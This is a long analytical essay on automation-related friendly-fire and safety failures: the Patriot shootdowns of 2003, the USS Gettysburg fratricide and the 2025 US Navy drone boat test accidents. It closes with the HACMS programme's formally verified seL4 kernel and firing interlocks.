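| Ready | Launch only if an operator authorises it | Launch unless an operator stops it |

An operator can also abort an interceptor in flight.

Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, a short-lived American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot covers lower and much busier airspace. Early studies that Hawley worked on found the automatic mode unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and Patriot entered service in 1984 with guidance that crews should not use the mode. Crews turned to it in the 1991 Gulf War because intercepting Iraq's Scud missiles involved too many steps for operators to perform in time. Hawley believes that the Army then became complacent and relied on it too much.

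### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, an RAF Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them, and the battery got no reply to its identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, killing both men in the aircraft.

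An RAF board of inquiry found several contributory factors. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide and were so broad that a Tornado beginning its descent met them. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The US Army had also trained its Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. The board judged that if this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

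The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. They therefore lacked a wider picture of the air traffic around them. Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes, and the board thought the weak radio link might have made it harder for the battery to receive them. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado did not reply to it.

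The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times in flight. But a switch's position shows only the setting the crew has selected, not whether the equipment is working. The most likely explanation was a failed power supply, and investigators learned that the cockpit might not indicate some such failures. The display was therefore wrong in the aircraft that the weapon hit. Procedures existed for returning without IFF, but the crew could use them only if they knew that theirs had failed.

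The board listed both the missing Mode 1 codes and the broken transponder as contributory factors. But if the power failure disabled both modes, loading the codes would have made no difference. It is unclear from the British summary whether the failure affected both.

US Central Command's investigation put more weight on the transponder than the British analysis did, finding that its failure had caused the misidentification and that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British analysis is more useful because some transponders are bound to fail in a large air campaign, and the battery had no good way to handle such a failure.

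The public findings don't establish which mode the battery was in, though the wording of the British summary suggests that the crew fired the missile themselves. Hawley attributes both 2003 losses to reliance on automatic mode. The mode may have mattered less than it seems, because a crew that trusts the system's label for a target and has only a minute to act will usually do what the software would have done.

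The commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. He also wanted each aircraft to exchange an IFF signal with a control centre after take-off. This is a better check than looking at the switches, because it tests whether a reply reaches the control centre.

### The F/A-18 and the order to bring launchers to ready

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted targets checked again before any battery fired. Hawley writes that they left the batteries in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby, so standby served as a lockout.

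On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18C back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference created a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and when the interceptor's seeker began to search, it found White's aircraft.

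After launchers move from standby to ready, an operator still has to authorise a launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system can fire without further authorisation. The safety of the order therefore depended on the mode, which the order did not mention and the tactical director had either forgotten or never known. The launchers worked as designed, so testing each one separately would have found no fault. Testers would have had to examine the mode and the launcher state together, along with the words people used to change them.

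On this account, nobody had to do anything after the order for the system to fire. The outcome also depended on a false track already in the system and on nobody stopping the launch or aborting the interceptor. An Army board thought that the tactical director had enough evidence to abort after the launch and recommended a formal reprimand. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. He is probably right that a better procedure would have helped more than a faster reaction. For example, the commanders could have switched the batteries to semi-automatic before anyone made the launchers ready, though that would have slowed their response to a real ballistic missile, perhaps by too much.

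Central Command's official summary, released in December 2004, twenty months after the loss, is much shorter. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported the summary's conclusion that two Patriot batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. It did not explain why the batteries made this mistake.

This differs slightly from Hawley's account, in which the batteries were tracking something that did not exist and the interceptor found the jet by itself. The difference affects the remedy, because a better transponder can correct the label on a real aircraft but cannot help with a false track, which has no transponder. If interference affected both batteries, their agreement would also have been weaker confirmation than it appeared. The two accounts of the procedures are easier to reconcile, since Hawley says that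 the crews did what they had been trained to do, and training can depart from the written rules.

Hawley's explanation is plausible, but it rests largely on one witness who was not in the control station. He was in a good position to know, since he led the Army's work on operator vigilance after the losses and later spoke with the officer who had run its inquiry. But he published his account fourteen years after the event, in what he calls "a mostly personal story", and the Central Command summary neither confirms nor contradicts the order.

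The Air Force responded by withdrawing the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and requiring them to get its specific approval for each launch. Hawley considers this process too slow for many ballistic missiles. Patriot fired no more interceptors in that campaign, and Hawley adds that, by luck, no more ballistic missiles arrived.

### Four thousand friendly aircraft for each missile

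The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that gives the Pentagon independent advice, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Over 30 days, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period. The board put the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1.

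Suppose the software mislabels one friendly aircraft in a thousand as a missile and never misses a real missile. For each real missile, 4,000 friendly aircraft pass by, and the software would mislabel four of them. Only one in five "missiles" on the operator's screen would therefore be real, even though the software labels 99.9 per cent of friendly aircraft correctly.

In general, if there are R friendly aircraft for each missile, the software mislabels a fraction f of them, and it recognises a fraction s of real missiles, then

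P(real missile, given the label "missile") = s / (s + R × f).

With s = 1 and f = 0.001, the answer depends entirely on the traffic:

| Friendly aircraft per missile | False targets per real one | Chance that the label is right |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4 | 20% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 91% |
| 1 | 0.001 | 99.9% |

The same software can therefore be reliable during a mass missile attack but unreliable when friendly aircraft are returning. This supports the Defense Science Board's criticism that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq. A figure for the label's reliability is meaningful only if testers also state the air traffic they assumed.

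IFF matters so much because it lowers f. Suppose one friendly aircraft in 100 flies a path resembling a missile's and one in ten fails to answer an IFF signal. If these problems are independent, one aircraft in 1,000 has both, which is the rate used above. If only one in 100 failed to answer, there would be 0.4 false targets for each real missile instead of four. The board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in Iraq. Many training exercises had already revealed the weakness, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

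Patriot's record was much better than the example. Batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. Still, two of the eleven engagements that Hawley counts, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. Neither figure includes any wrong labels that did not lead to a launch. The board estimated that batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With that many observations, even Walske's one-in-a-million limit for nuclear weapons in accidents would allow a few losses.

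If friendly aircraft outnumber real targets 4,000 to 1, the software can mislabel only one friendly aircraft in 400,000 to keep false targets to one for every hundred real ones. By the 3/p rule, testers would need to see it label about 1.2 million friendly aircraft without an error. The size of this test is less of an obstacle because they can record how the software labels ordinary traffic without launching anything. However, peacetime flights may not resemble flights in a war, when damaged aircraft take unusual routes and crews work from codes that change.

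### Supervising an automatic weapon

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over Patriot's major actions, which would help only if they could tell when the software was wrong. If the software labelled four friendly aircraft as missiles for every real missile, a crew that rejected nine in ten of the false labels would fire at two friendly aircraft for every five real missiles. A crew that approved every label would fire at 20, the same number as in automatic mode.

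Hawley argues that the Army had prepared its Patriot crews to approve the system's decisions. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and the prevailing view was that the system should be trusted without question. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The British board called the crew that shot down the Tornado fully trained, but noted that their training had not focused on identifying false alarms; when every target in training is real, operators learn that approval is always correct.

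Supervision is hard even for well-trained people. Operators who monitor an automatic weapon are less familiar with what it is doing than those who aim and fire a weapon themselves. They have little to do for hours, then have to understand an unfamiliar situation within seconds. In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that more simulator time can fully solve this, because it is hard to train for the extreme situations in which people most need to intervene.

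Hawley had warned the Army about these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper. In *Patriot Wars*, he recalls a technical specialist on the later investigation telling him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley is not a neutral judge of his own forecast, but the British board and the Defense Science Board independently reached similar conclusions about misplaced trust in the software.

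The Army added more oversight of decisions to fire and taught operators to question the system's labels. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script. He accepts that automation is necessary against large missile attacks, and that operators who distrust it can also cause harm in those attacks by holding it back.

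Part of the problem starts with how armed forces buy software. Hawley criticises a process that fixes detailed requirements at the start and then moves through development, testing and fielding in sequence. *Machine Failing* (2024) also uses the Patriot losses as an example of how acquisition and software development contribute to military accidents. It is easy to specify that an operator must approve an engagement, and testers can confirm that the approval button works. To show that the approval protects anyone, they would have to mix false targets into realistic trials and count how many the crew rejects.

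### USS Gettysburg

By 2024 the US Navy's ships and aircraft were much better connected than the Patriot crews had been in 2003. USS Gettysburg commanded air and missile defence for the carrier USS Harry S. Truman's strike group in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces in Yemen were firing missiles and drones at ships. The cruiser had the newer Mode 5 version of IFF. It also had Link 16, a data network on which ships and aircraft share their positions and identities, and the Cooperative Engagement Capability, which lets them combine their tracks of airborne objects.

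All three had known problems when the ship deployed, according to *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (2026), Indian Air Force officer Shukla's analysis of the Navy's redacted investigation. The watch officer's logbook recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 faults a day in the preceding week. In the last five hours before the shootdown, the crew dealt with five IFF failures and resets but did not report them to the strike group. Link 16 was also down for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

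The IFF display sometimes showed old data or omitted Mode 5 replies, and the system sometimes failed to match replies with the shared tracks. Old data is particularly dangerous because the display can look normal, whereas the missile crews at F.E. Warren saw error messages. Several watchstanders told investigators about the frequent faults, but The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that those on duty during the shootdown did not know that IFF wasn't working. The investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that both IFF and Link 16 were functioning.

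#### The night of 21 December

That evening the carrier launched its first strike on Houthi positions, and the Houthis responded sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. Commanders reassigned some of the returning jets to defend the ships. Gettysburg's crew had missed the planning for the strike and had only a few printed slides from the briefing. They believed all friendly aircraft had landed. That belief is equivalent to setting R to zero in the base-rate formula, which makes every unidentified track look hostile.

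Several jets were in fact still airborne. At about 11.23 p.m. GMT, Gettysburg detected two F/A-18Fs returning to the carrier, and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before so that a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar. Within about two minutes, the cruiser announced it was engaging and fired. The lead jet was already slowing to land and had checked in with the carrier's controllers. Its crew saw the missile turn towards them and ejected.

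About 40 seconds after the first launch, Gettysburg fired at the other jet. The pilot switched on the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the jet. The ship also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

Elsewhere in the strike group, a military lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the supposed missile had been. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer responsible for the strike group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, Air Force Times reports. The group worked by "command by negation", under which subordinates act within their commander's intent unless a superior stops them. For supervisors, this resembles Patriot's automatic mode. It saves time when the subordinate is right, but a superior had about 40 seconds to understand the mistake and pass on an order to stop the second launch.

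#### Crew or equipment

The investigators blamed the captain most heavily. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) quotes their finding that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports their finding that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the mistake.

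The Navy's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a crew that did not challenge its captain enough. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, which supports the point about training. But the explanation is incomplete because it doesn't mention the faulty equipment. An operator who does not know that IFF has failed will take the lack of a friendly reply as evidence that the aircraft may not be friendly.

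Navy officials told reporters, including The War Zone, that a software problem with identification friend or foe (IFF) affected ships across the fleet. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the combat system that links a warship's radar and weapons. Other ships also run Aegis, so they can use the same repairs.

The Patriot battery that hit the Tornado lacked a good link to other units, and the Defense Science Board wanted better connections between air defences. Gettysburg had those connections, and others in its group could see that the tracks were friendly. More links would probably have helped the Patriot crew, but Gettysburg's links were also additional equipment whose condition somebody had to check.

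### What each inquiry could reconstruct

The RAF board worked from the Tornado's accident data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses. The US Army shared its evidence openly, and the board said it could not have obtained such an accurate picture without that help. The board determined that the aircraft was at 17,938 feet, ruled out an attempt to eject and identified which codes the battery lacked.

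The board could not establish when the Tornado's transponder stopped working, and found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any IFF signal during the mission. An RAF air-defence unit regularly checked departing aircraft and logged no fault for this one. But because the unit logged only faults, the lack of an entry could mean either that the transponder passed the check or that no check took place. A record of every signal and reply would have shown whether the aircraft took off with a working transponder, and might have shown when it stopped working.

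Outsiders know far less about the loss of the F/A-18. Ten months later, *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) still described the circumstances as hidden by the secrecy of an Army investigation. The eventual summary reported the misidentification but not its cause, and the Defense Science Board's full report is classified. In the public version, the board says that for the friendly-fire incidents in general there was often "insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure". A time-stamped record of the mode, launcher states and voice orders would be enough to test Hawley's account, but if the Army has such a record, it has not published it.

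The 152-page Gettysburg investigation follows the events almost minute by minute. Investigators combined the watch officer's logbook and the radio calls with interviews from both the ship and the aircraft. They also verified and used an account by the pilot of the lost jet that a third party had posted on social media. Investigators could check these sources against one another to some extent, since the aircrew saw the launches from outside and had no reason to protect the cruiser. However, the Navy was investigating itself, and it redacted names, disciplinary measures and many of the conclusions.

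The logbook was also available before the shootdown. A rule that sent reports of repeated IFF failures straight to the strike group's staff would have let them use the same entries while the jets were still in the air. The staff could then have required the cruiser's crew to confirm each unidentified track with the carrier before firing, though this would have somewhat delayed the response to a real missile.

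## The US Navy's drone boat tests of 2025

The drone boats that the US Navy tested off California in 2025 were new, whereas the US military had operated Patriot and Aegis for decades before the shootdowns. The boats combined products from several companies, some of them rivals. One company built the boat, another wrote the autonomy software, and operators sent commands from a distance. One company's product could therefore show a boat as "off" while another company's product could still move it.

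At least one of the tests was part of Replicator, a $1 billion Pentagon programme that began in 2023 and aimed to deliver thousands of air and sea drones by August 2025. Its boats included the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a 16-foot vessel from BlackSea Technologies. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) reports that a GARC can carry 1,000 pounds, run autonomously or by remote control, and perform missions that include surveillance and strikes. The boats in these tests were probably unarmed.

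Reuters reported in August 2025 that Ukraine's sea drones are mainly remote-controlled, while the US Navy wants boats that can move in swarms without human command. Autonomy adds a second source of steering commands on board, so the people around the boat have to know which one is controlling it.

### May: thirty boats and a night of towing

In May 2025 the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, autonomy software from the defence company Anduril. The boats rejected the operators' inputs and automatically idled, which left them "dead" in the water and a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise. Military personnel towed them in overnight, finishing at 9 a.m. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes this account from a Wall Street Journal article of 27 November 2025.

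The operators expected the boats to be ready to accept orders and could soon see that they had stopped, but the reason was probably harder to find. A boat should reject an order that arrives garbled or comes from a console that is not registered to operate it, so a rejection can mean that a control is working. Unless the boat also reports why it rejected the order, its operator cannot tell a proper rejection from a fault. The Navy could have looked for this problem earlier by loading the exact software configuration onto one boat and sending it every type of order before launching the rest. After the boats idled, towing them was the only intervention known to have worked.

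The best evidence about the cause is a routine follow-up report that the Wall Street Journal viewed. In it, four sailors complained of continuous violations of security and safety, and wrote that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and vetted the software configuration. The Navy replied that it had handled the exercise safely, which could be true even if the sailors were right about the risk in later exercises.

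Anduril answered this and other critical coverage in a blog post. DroneXL (2025) reports that the company called such failures "an essential and unavoidable part of the development process". According to Chomsky, in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company said that a software fault, fixed before testing resumed, had forced crews to tow several boats to shore. It added that large integration events are the right place for such problems to appear because they combine systems built on different assumptions. This is a fair defence of finding faults in tests, but it does not address the sailors' complaint about the guidance they received, and a test with thirty boats at once is a large one in which to discover a wrong configuration.

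The accounts also differ on how many boats idled. The Wall Street Journal passage reads as though all 30 did, The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number at more than a dozen, and Anduril mentioned only "several" that needed a tow.

### When stopping is the hazard

Idling is an obvious fail-safe state for a small boat because it prevents the boat from ramming anything under its own power and requires almost nothing on board to keep working. But an idle boat drifts, and at one knot it would travel about 15 kilometres in eight hours, perhaps into a shipping lane. Other crews may not see it at night. International collision rules require a vessel that cannot manoeuvre to show two red lights, but they exempt most vessels shorter than 12 metres, and a GARC is less than 5 metres long.

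The alternatives also have drawbacks. A boat needs its engine, satellite navigation and steering software to hold its position, and one of these may have failed. Returning to port can send an unsupervised boat through busier water. An anchor works only where the water is shallow enough. A sensible design would probably use different fail-safe states in a harbour, in a crowded exercise area and on the open sea. It would also have the boat broadcast its position and condition using a separate battery, which would help wherever the boat stopped.

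A fail-safe state that works for one boat can also overwhelm support crews when thirty boats enter it at once. Suppose a test has five support boats, and each takes 90 minutes to tow in one idle boat and return. Recovering a single boat would take one trip, but recovering thirty would take six trips per support boat, or nine hours. Thirty boats running the same software may well idle together, but testers who had tried the idle state on only one boat at a time would have had no reason to ask for more support boats.

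### June: a boat that would not stay off

On 23 June, support boats were towing drone boats out of Channel Islands Harbor for another test. The drone boats' engines were in neutral, and their autonomy was supposed to stay off until they were far enough out to sea. At about 3.28 p.m. one of them accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. He declined medical attention.

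The most detailed account is in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026). The Isegoria blog post *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026) reproduces the passage. Replicator was testing GARCs with autonomy software from two companies, L3Harris and Anduril, and this boat ran the L3Harris version. Manson writes that the boat's autonomy mode, which required it to stay 80 metres from all other objects, had somehow turned on. The boat sped off with the towline still attached. It repeatedly sped up and slowed down, then crossed back and forth in front of the towboat until the towboat capsized.

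The drone boat then turned back and sped toward the overturned vessel. The captain of another towboat put his boat between the drone and the man in the water, and a third crew pulled the man out. About three minutes had passed since the first lurch.

The captain had every reason to think the boat he was towing was inert. He could not take control of it, and Manson's account suggests that he had no clear display of its mode, since the boats gained a prominent one only afterwards. An operator on the dock could send the boat commands, but none of the accounts mentions an attempt to stop it from there. The people who intervened used their own boats, at some risk to themselves.

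The 80-metre rule makes sense in open water. In a harbour, a towline is probably much shorter than 80 metres, so the software would have been steering the boat away from the vessel towing it. Docks and other boats were presumably also within that distance, which may explain the erratic path. The rule does not obviously explain why the boat then headed for the towboat, and Manson says the reason remains unclear.

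According to her, the software followed its distance rule in a situation the rule did not suit. A sensor on the towing point that kept the propeller from turning while a line was attached would have been a simple interlock against this kind of accident.

#### Three versions of the cause

The Navy gave the earliest and shortest account. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a spokesperson for Naval Information Warfare Systems Command, who said a preliminary investigation pointed to an "inadvertent command that turned the engine on". Spokespersons did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether a person or a technical malfunction was responsible, and they declined to confirm that the boat was a GARC.

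Manson writes, more specifically, that a safety investigation blamed an operator on the dock who had mistakenly sent the boat a message disabling the safety lock meant to keep it from switching into autonomy mode. Turning on an engine and releasing a lock on the autonomy software are different actions, though one could have led to the other. Her account is probably more reliable, since the Navy's statement described only preliminary findings. But the Navy does not appear to have published the investigation, and a record of the commands sent to the boat would settle the matter.

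An unnamed person with direct knowledge of the events told Reuters that both this accident and the July collision resulted from a mixture of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. A better-designed console might be enough to prevent another accident like the one in June if a single slip on the dock caused it, but if the boat's systems also failed to communicate properly, the same kind of accident could happen even with a perfect console.

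L3Harris told Manson that the operator who caused the problem did not work for the company, and that its software had shown it could control uncrewed platforms from different manufacturers. The first point may well be correct, but the second doesn't assure a towboat captain that the software will reliably refrain from controlling someone else's boat. BlackSea did not tell DefenseScoop whether the boat was one of its own, and BlackSea and the Navy later declined to comment to Reuters.

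### What "off" means on a boat from several suppliers

A lock that prevents autonomy mode is different from autonomy software that is switched off. In the simplest model, the software moves the boat if it is trying to steer and the lock is open:

boat moves by itself = (software trying to steer) AND (lock open)

This gives four combinations for a boat under tow:

| Autonomy software | Lock | Boat | Further changes needed before it moves |
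|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Closed | Still | Two |
| Off | Open | Still | One |
| Trying to steer | Closed | Still | One |
| Trying to steer | Open | Moving | None |

The three combinations that keep the drone boat stationary look the same from the towboat. The captain would have wanted the first, which puts two barriers between him and a moving drone. In Manson's account, a single mistaken message set the drone moving. The software may already have been trying to steer when the tow began, leaving the closed lock as the only barrier. Alternatively, the message may have both opened the lock and started the software. Both barriers would then have failed from a common cause, as safety devices did at Goldsboro when the bomber broke up. Manson's account does not establish which happened.

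The boat's onboard controls might report that autonomy is "off" because they are ignoring the autonomy software's commands, while the software reports that it is running and has a course to follow. Both reports can be accurate, but an operator who sees only the first will think that the software is idle.

Neutral gear has a similar problem. It disconnects the propeller only until something shifts the gear, so it adds no protection against the autonomy software if that software can shift gears.

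To check the boat's state before a tow, a crew would need a separate report from each layer and a rule that the tow starts only when all the reports agree. A physical test would be better still. With the boat tied to the dock and people well clear, the crew could send it the commands that should have no effect and watch whether the propeller turned. This test would have exposed a boat that needed only one message to start moving, if the crew had included that message.

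Someone has to be responsible for testing the combined states and for repeating the tests whenever a supplier changes its software, as the Pentagon's retesting rule requires for weapons. No public account identifies who had that job in June. Designers could reduce the work by separating the layers, so that the autonomy software reaches the engine only through one small, well-tested program.

### July: a moving boat and a stalled one

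During a Navy test off California in July, a drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix the software problem, another drone boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision. Two of its sources verified the videos, and the landscape, the shape of the boat and the marking GARC-096 matched other images.

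The boats came from two competitors, Saronic and BlackSea. The Maritime Executive concluded from the footage that the drifting boat was a Saronic Corsair and the boat that struck it was a BlackSea GARC. It thought this was the first high-profile accidental collision between two drone vessels.

The first boat should have been able to manoeuvre, and the second should have kept clear of it. Officials knew that the first boat had stalled, but that information also had to reach the second boat or someone who could stop it. The second boat might have avoided the first if its sensors had detected the obstacle, if the stalled boat had broadcast a warning, or if an operator had ordered every boat in the area to stop. The published accounts do not establish whether the second boat was under remote control, which autonomy software it had, or whether any collision avoidance was active.

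An operator would have had little time to react. A boat travelling at 30 knots covers 80 metres in about five seconds, and people busy diagnosing one boat are unlikely to be watching the others closely. A standing rule that all nearby boats stop when one breaks down would not depend on anyone's reactions. But it would leave more boats drifting, which was the problem in May, so it would work best if the boats were already well apart.

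The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment on the accident. The Pentagon did not answer questions about its cause, and a spokesperson said only that the tests followed a "competitive and iterative approach, between operators and industry". The explanation therefore comes mostly from the unnamed person who spoke to Reuters, although the video is excellent evidence of what happened on the water.

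### Baltimore, 2024

An official inquiry can settle questions that a video leaves open. The US Coast Guard found that an autonomous vessel involved in a collision in Baltimore in August 2024 was undergoing a test with its anti-collision system disabled. Improving the system would not prevent a collision that happens while it is disabled, but someone who had seen only footage might conclude that the system had failed and try to improve it.

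Testers can have legitimate reasons for disabling a safety system, such as measuring how a boat steers without it. They then need a substitute, such as a person with a clear view and a working stop control, or an area free of other traffic. They also need to make it obvious to everyone nearby that the system is disabled. If the display shows only that autonomy is on, an observer may reasonably assume that the boat will avoid obstacles.

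The public has much less information about the California tests. The Navy issued one preliminary statement about June, the Wall Street Journal quoted a few lines of the sailors' report on May, and Manson summarised a safety investigation. Much of the remaining detail comes from anonymous sources. Reuters had a dozen sources for its wider report, so the overall picture is unlikely to be wrong, but readers cannot tell whether a particular source worked for a rival supplier. Anduril complained that the stories about its products repeated the same factual errors, "almost as if they stem from common sourcing". Publishing the findings would be the simplest way to resolve such complaints.

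### What has changed since

The training activity stopped for a safety stand-down immediately after the June accident, and the Navy said it was adding safety procedures. Manson reports that the drone boats also received a physical button to block accidental commands of this kind and a prominent display of their operating mode, and that rival companies were to start sharing safety lessons.

The button is the most useful of these if it works independently of the software. A person on the dock cannot release it by sending the wrong message, and a towboat's crew can check it by looking. But the button protects people only until it is released, and someone has to reach the boat at sea to release it. Reaching each boat is tolerable for a test but awkward when launching hundreds.

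The mode display would help a captain who was about to tow a boat already in the wrong mode. It would have helped less on 23 June if the mode changed only moments before the boat accelerated. Its value also depends on which layer supplies the information. A display of the lock's position would have shown "locked" until the mistaken message, even if the autonomy software was already running.

The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired the technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, two people told Reuters. L3Harris declined to discuss the contract but said it stood behind the safety of its product. Four people said the Navy office responsible for buying drone boats was under review after a series of setbacks. The Navy had already dismissed the office's head following a complaint to its inspector general, so his removal was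 not a response to the June and July accidents.

By the August 2025 deadline, Replicator had delivered hundreds of drones, far fewer than planned. Manson writes that at the time of the June test, its creators were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel. During the 2026 RIMPAC exercises, a different drone boat, a Saildrone Surveyor, launched two missiles near Hawaii, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Navy launches missiles from its first drone sailboat* (2026). Saildrone and Lockheed Martin developed the armed version, and a Navy remote engagement system controlled the launch. The firing shows that the parts can work together, but it is much weaker evidence that the launcher will stay safe when the vessel's navigation fails or when one part restarts without the others.

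Naval News' *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Integrated VAone and Lattice USV Autonomy* (2026) reported in October that Anduril had also returned to sea with its Lattice software, combined with a navigation system from the South Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai. The test took place near Long Beach on a 368-ton vessel and lasted about three and a half hours, with shore stations monitoring it throughout. The companies said it included emergency responses to system failures, according to The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy*.

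Practising failures is better than discovering them during a launch of thirty boats, but one demonstration can cover only a few failures, and the companies chose which ones. The choice of fail-safe state also matters more for a larger vessel, because a drifting 368-ton ship can do far more damage than a 16-foot boat and is much harder to tow.

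## The HACMS experiments: keeping flight-critical software apart from the rest

A mathematical proof, unlike a demonstration at sea, can cover every input a program might receive, provided somebody has written down exactly what the program must never do. From 2012 to 2017 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme to find out whether such proofs could protect real vehicles from hackers. Its researchers used proofs mainly to keep the software that flies an aircraft apart from the software that might go wrong, and did not try to prove everything.

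### Proving a firing interlock

Suppose a drone's firing circuit may close only while an operator's release is in force and the drone is inside its permitted area. The release, the position and the circuit each have two possible values, so the drone has eight possible states.

| Release in force | Inside the area | Circuit open | Circuit closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Allowed | Forbidden |
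| No | Yes | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Yes | No | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Yes | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |

Proving that the interlock works means showing that the drone starts in an allowed state and that no step leads from an allowed state to a forbidden one. Together, these conditions ensure that the drone can never reach a forbidden state.

Imagine that a programmer writes the rule "close the circuit when both conditions hold, and open it when the operator withdraws the release". Testers try the release inside the area and outside it, and the circuit behaves correctly each time. But anyone working through the table will come to the state in the bottom right corner and ask what happens if the wind carries the drone over the boundary. The release is still in force, so the circuit stays closed, and the drone is in a forbidden state. The repair is to recalculate the circuit on every cycle of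 the program:

circuit closed = (release in force) AND (inside the area)

Even this leaves a short delay between crossing the boundary and the next calculation. If a cycle takes 10 milliseconds, engineers can prove only that the circuit opens within 10 milliseconds of either condition failing. A drone flying at 30 metres per second would cover 30 centimetres in that time, which is probably acceptable, but someone has to decide whether it is.

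Listing every state of a program soon becomes impossible as the number of variables grows. A program with n independent on/off variables has 2ⁿ states. Twenty variables give about a million states, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A kilobyte of memory holds more than 8,000 such variables. Trials like the 300 stand-down orders described earlier can sample only a tiny fraction of these states.

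Proofs of larger programs therefore cover all the states at once, just as algebra proves that (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² without testing any numbers. The formula for the firing circuit includes only the release and the position. If the drone's software has 300 variables, the other 297 make no difference, as long as no other part of the software can change the circuit. That is a large assumption in ordinary software, where a fault in one part can often alter another part's data. Most of the protection in HACMS came from ensuring that the assumption held.

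### A kernel with a proof

The kernel is the core of an operating system, and it controls which programs can use the processor, the memory and the attached devices. HACMS built on seL4, a very small kernel from a research group in Sydney. Heiser, Klein and Andronick (2020), in *seL4 in Australia*, describe it as the first operating system with a proof of functional correctness that reaches its source code. Functional correctness means that everything the code can do is something its specification allows:

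behaviours of the code ⊆ behaviours in the specification

Anything researchers prove about the shorter, simpler specification is then also true of the code. A computer checks every step of the proof because people make mistakes in long proofs too.

A program running on seL4 can access a resource, such as a device or another program, only if it holds a "capability", a token that identifies the resource and lists what the holder may do to it. The researchers proved that no component can gain more authority than the system's access policy gives it, or alter data without that policy's permission.

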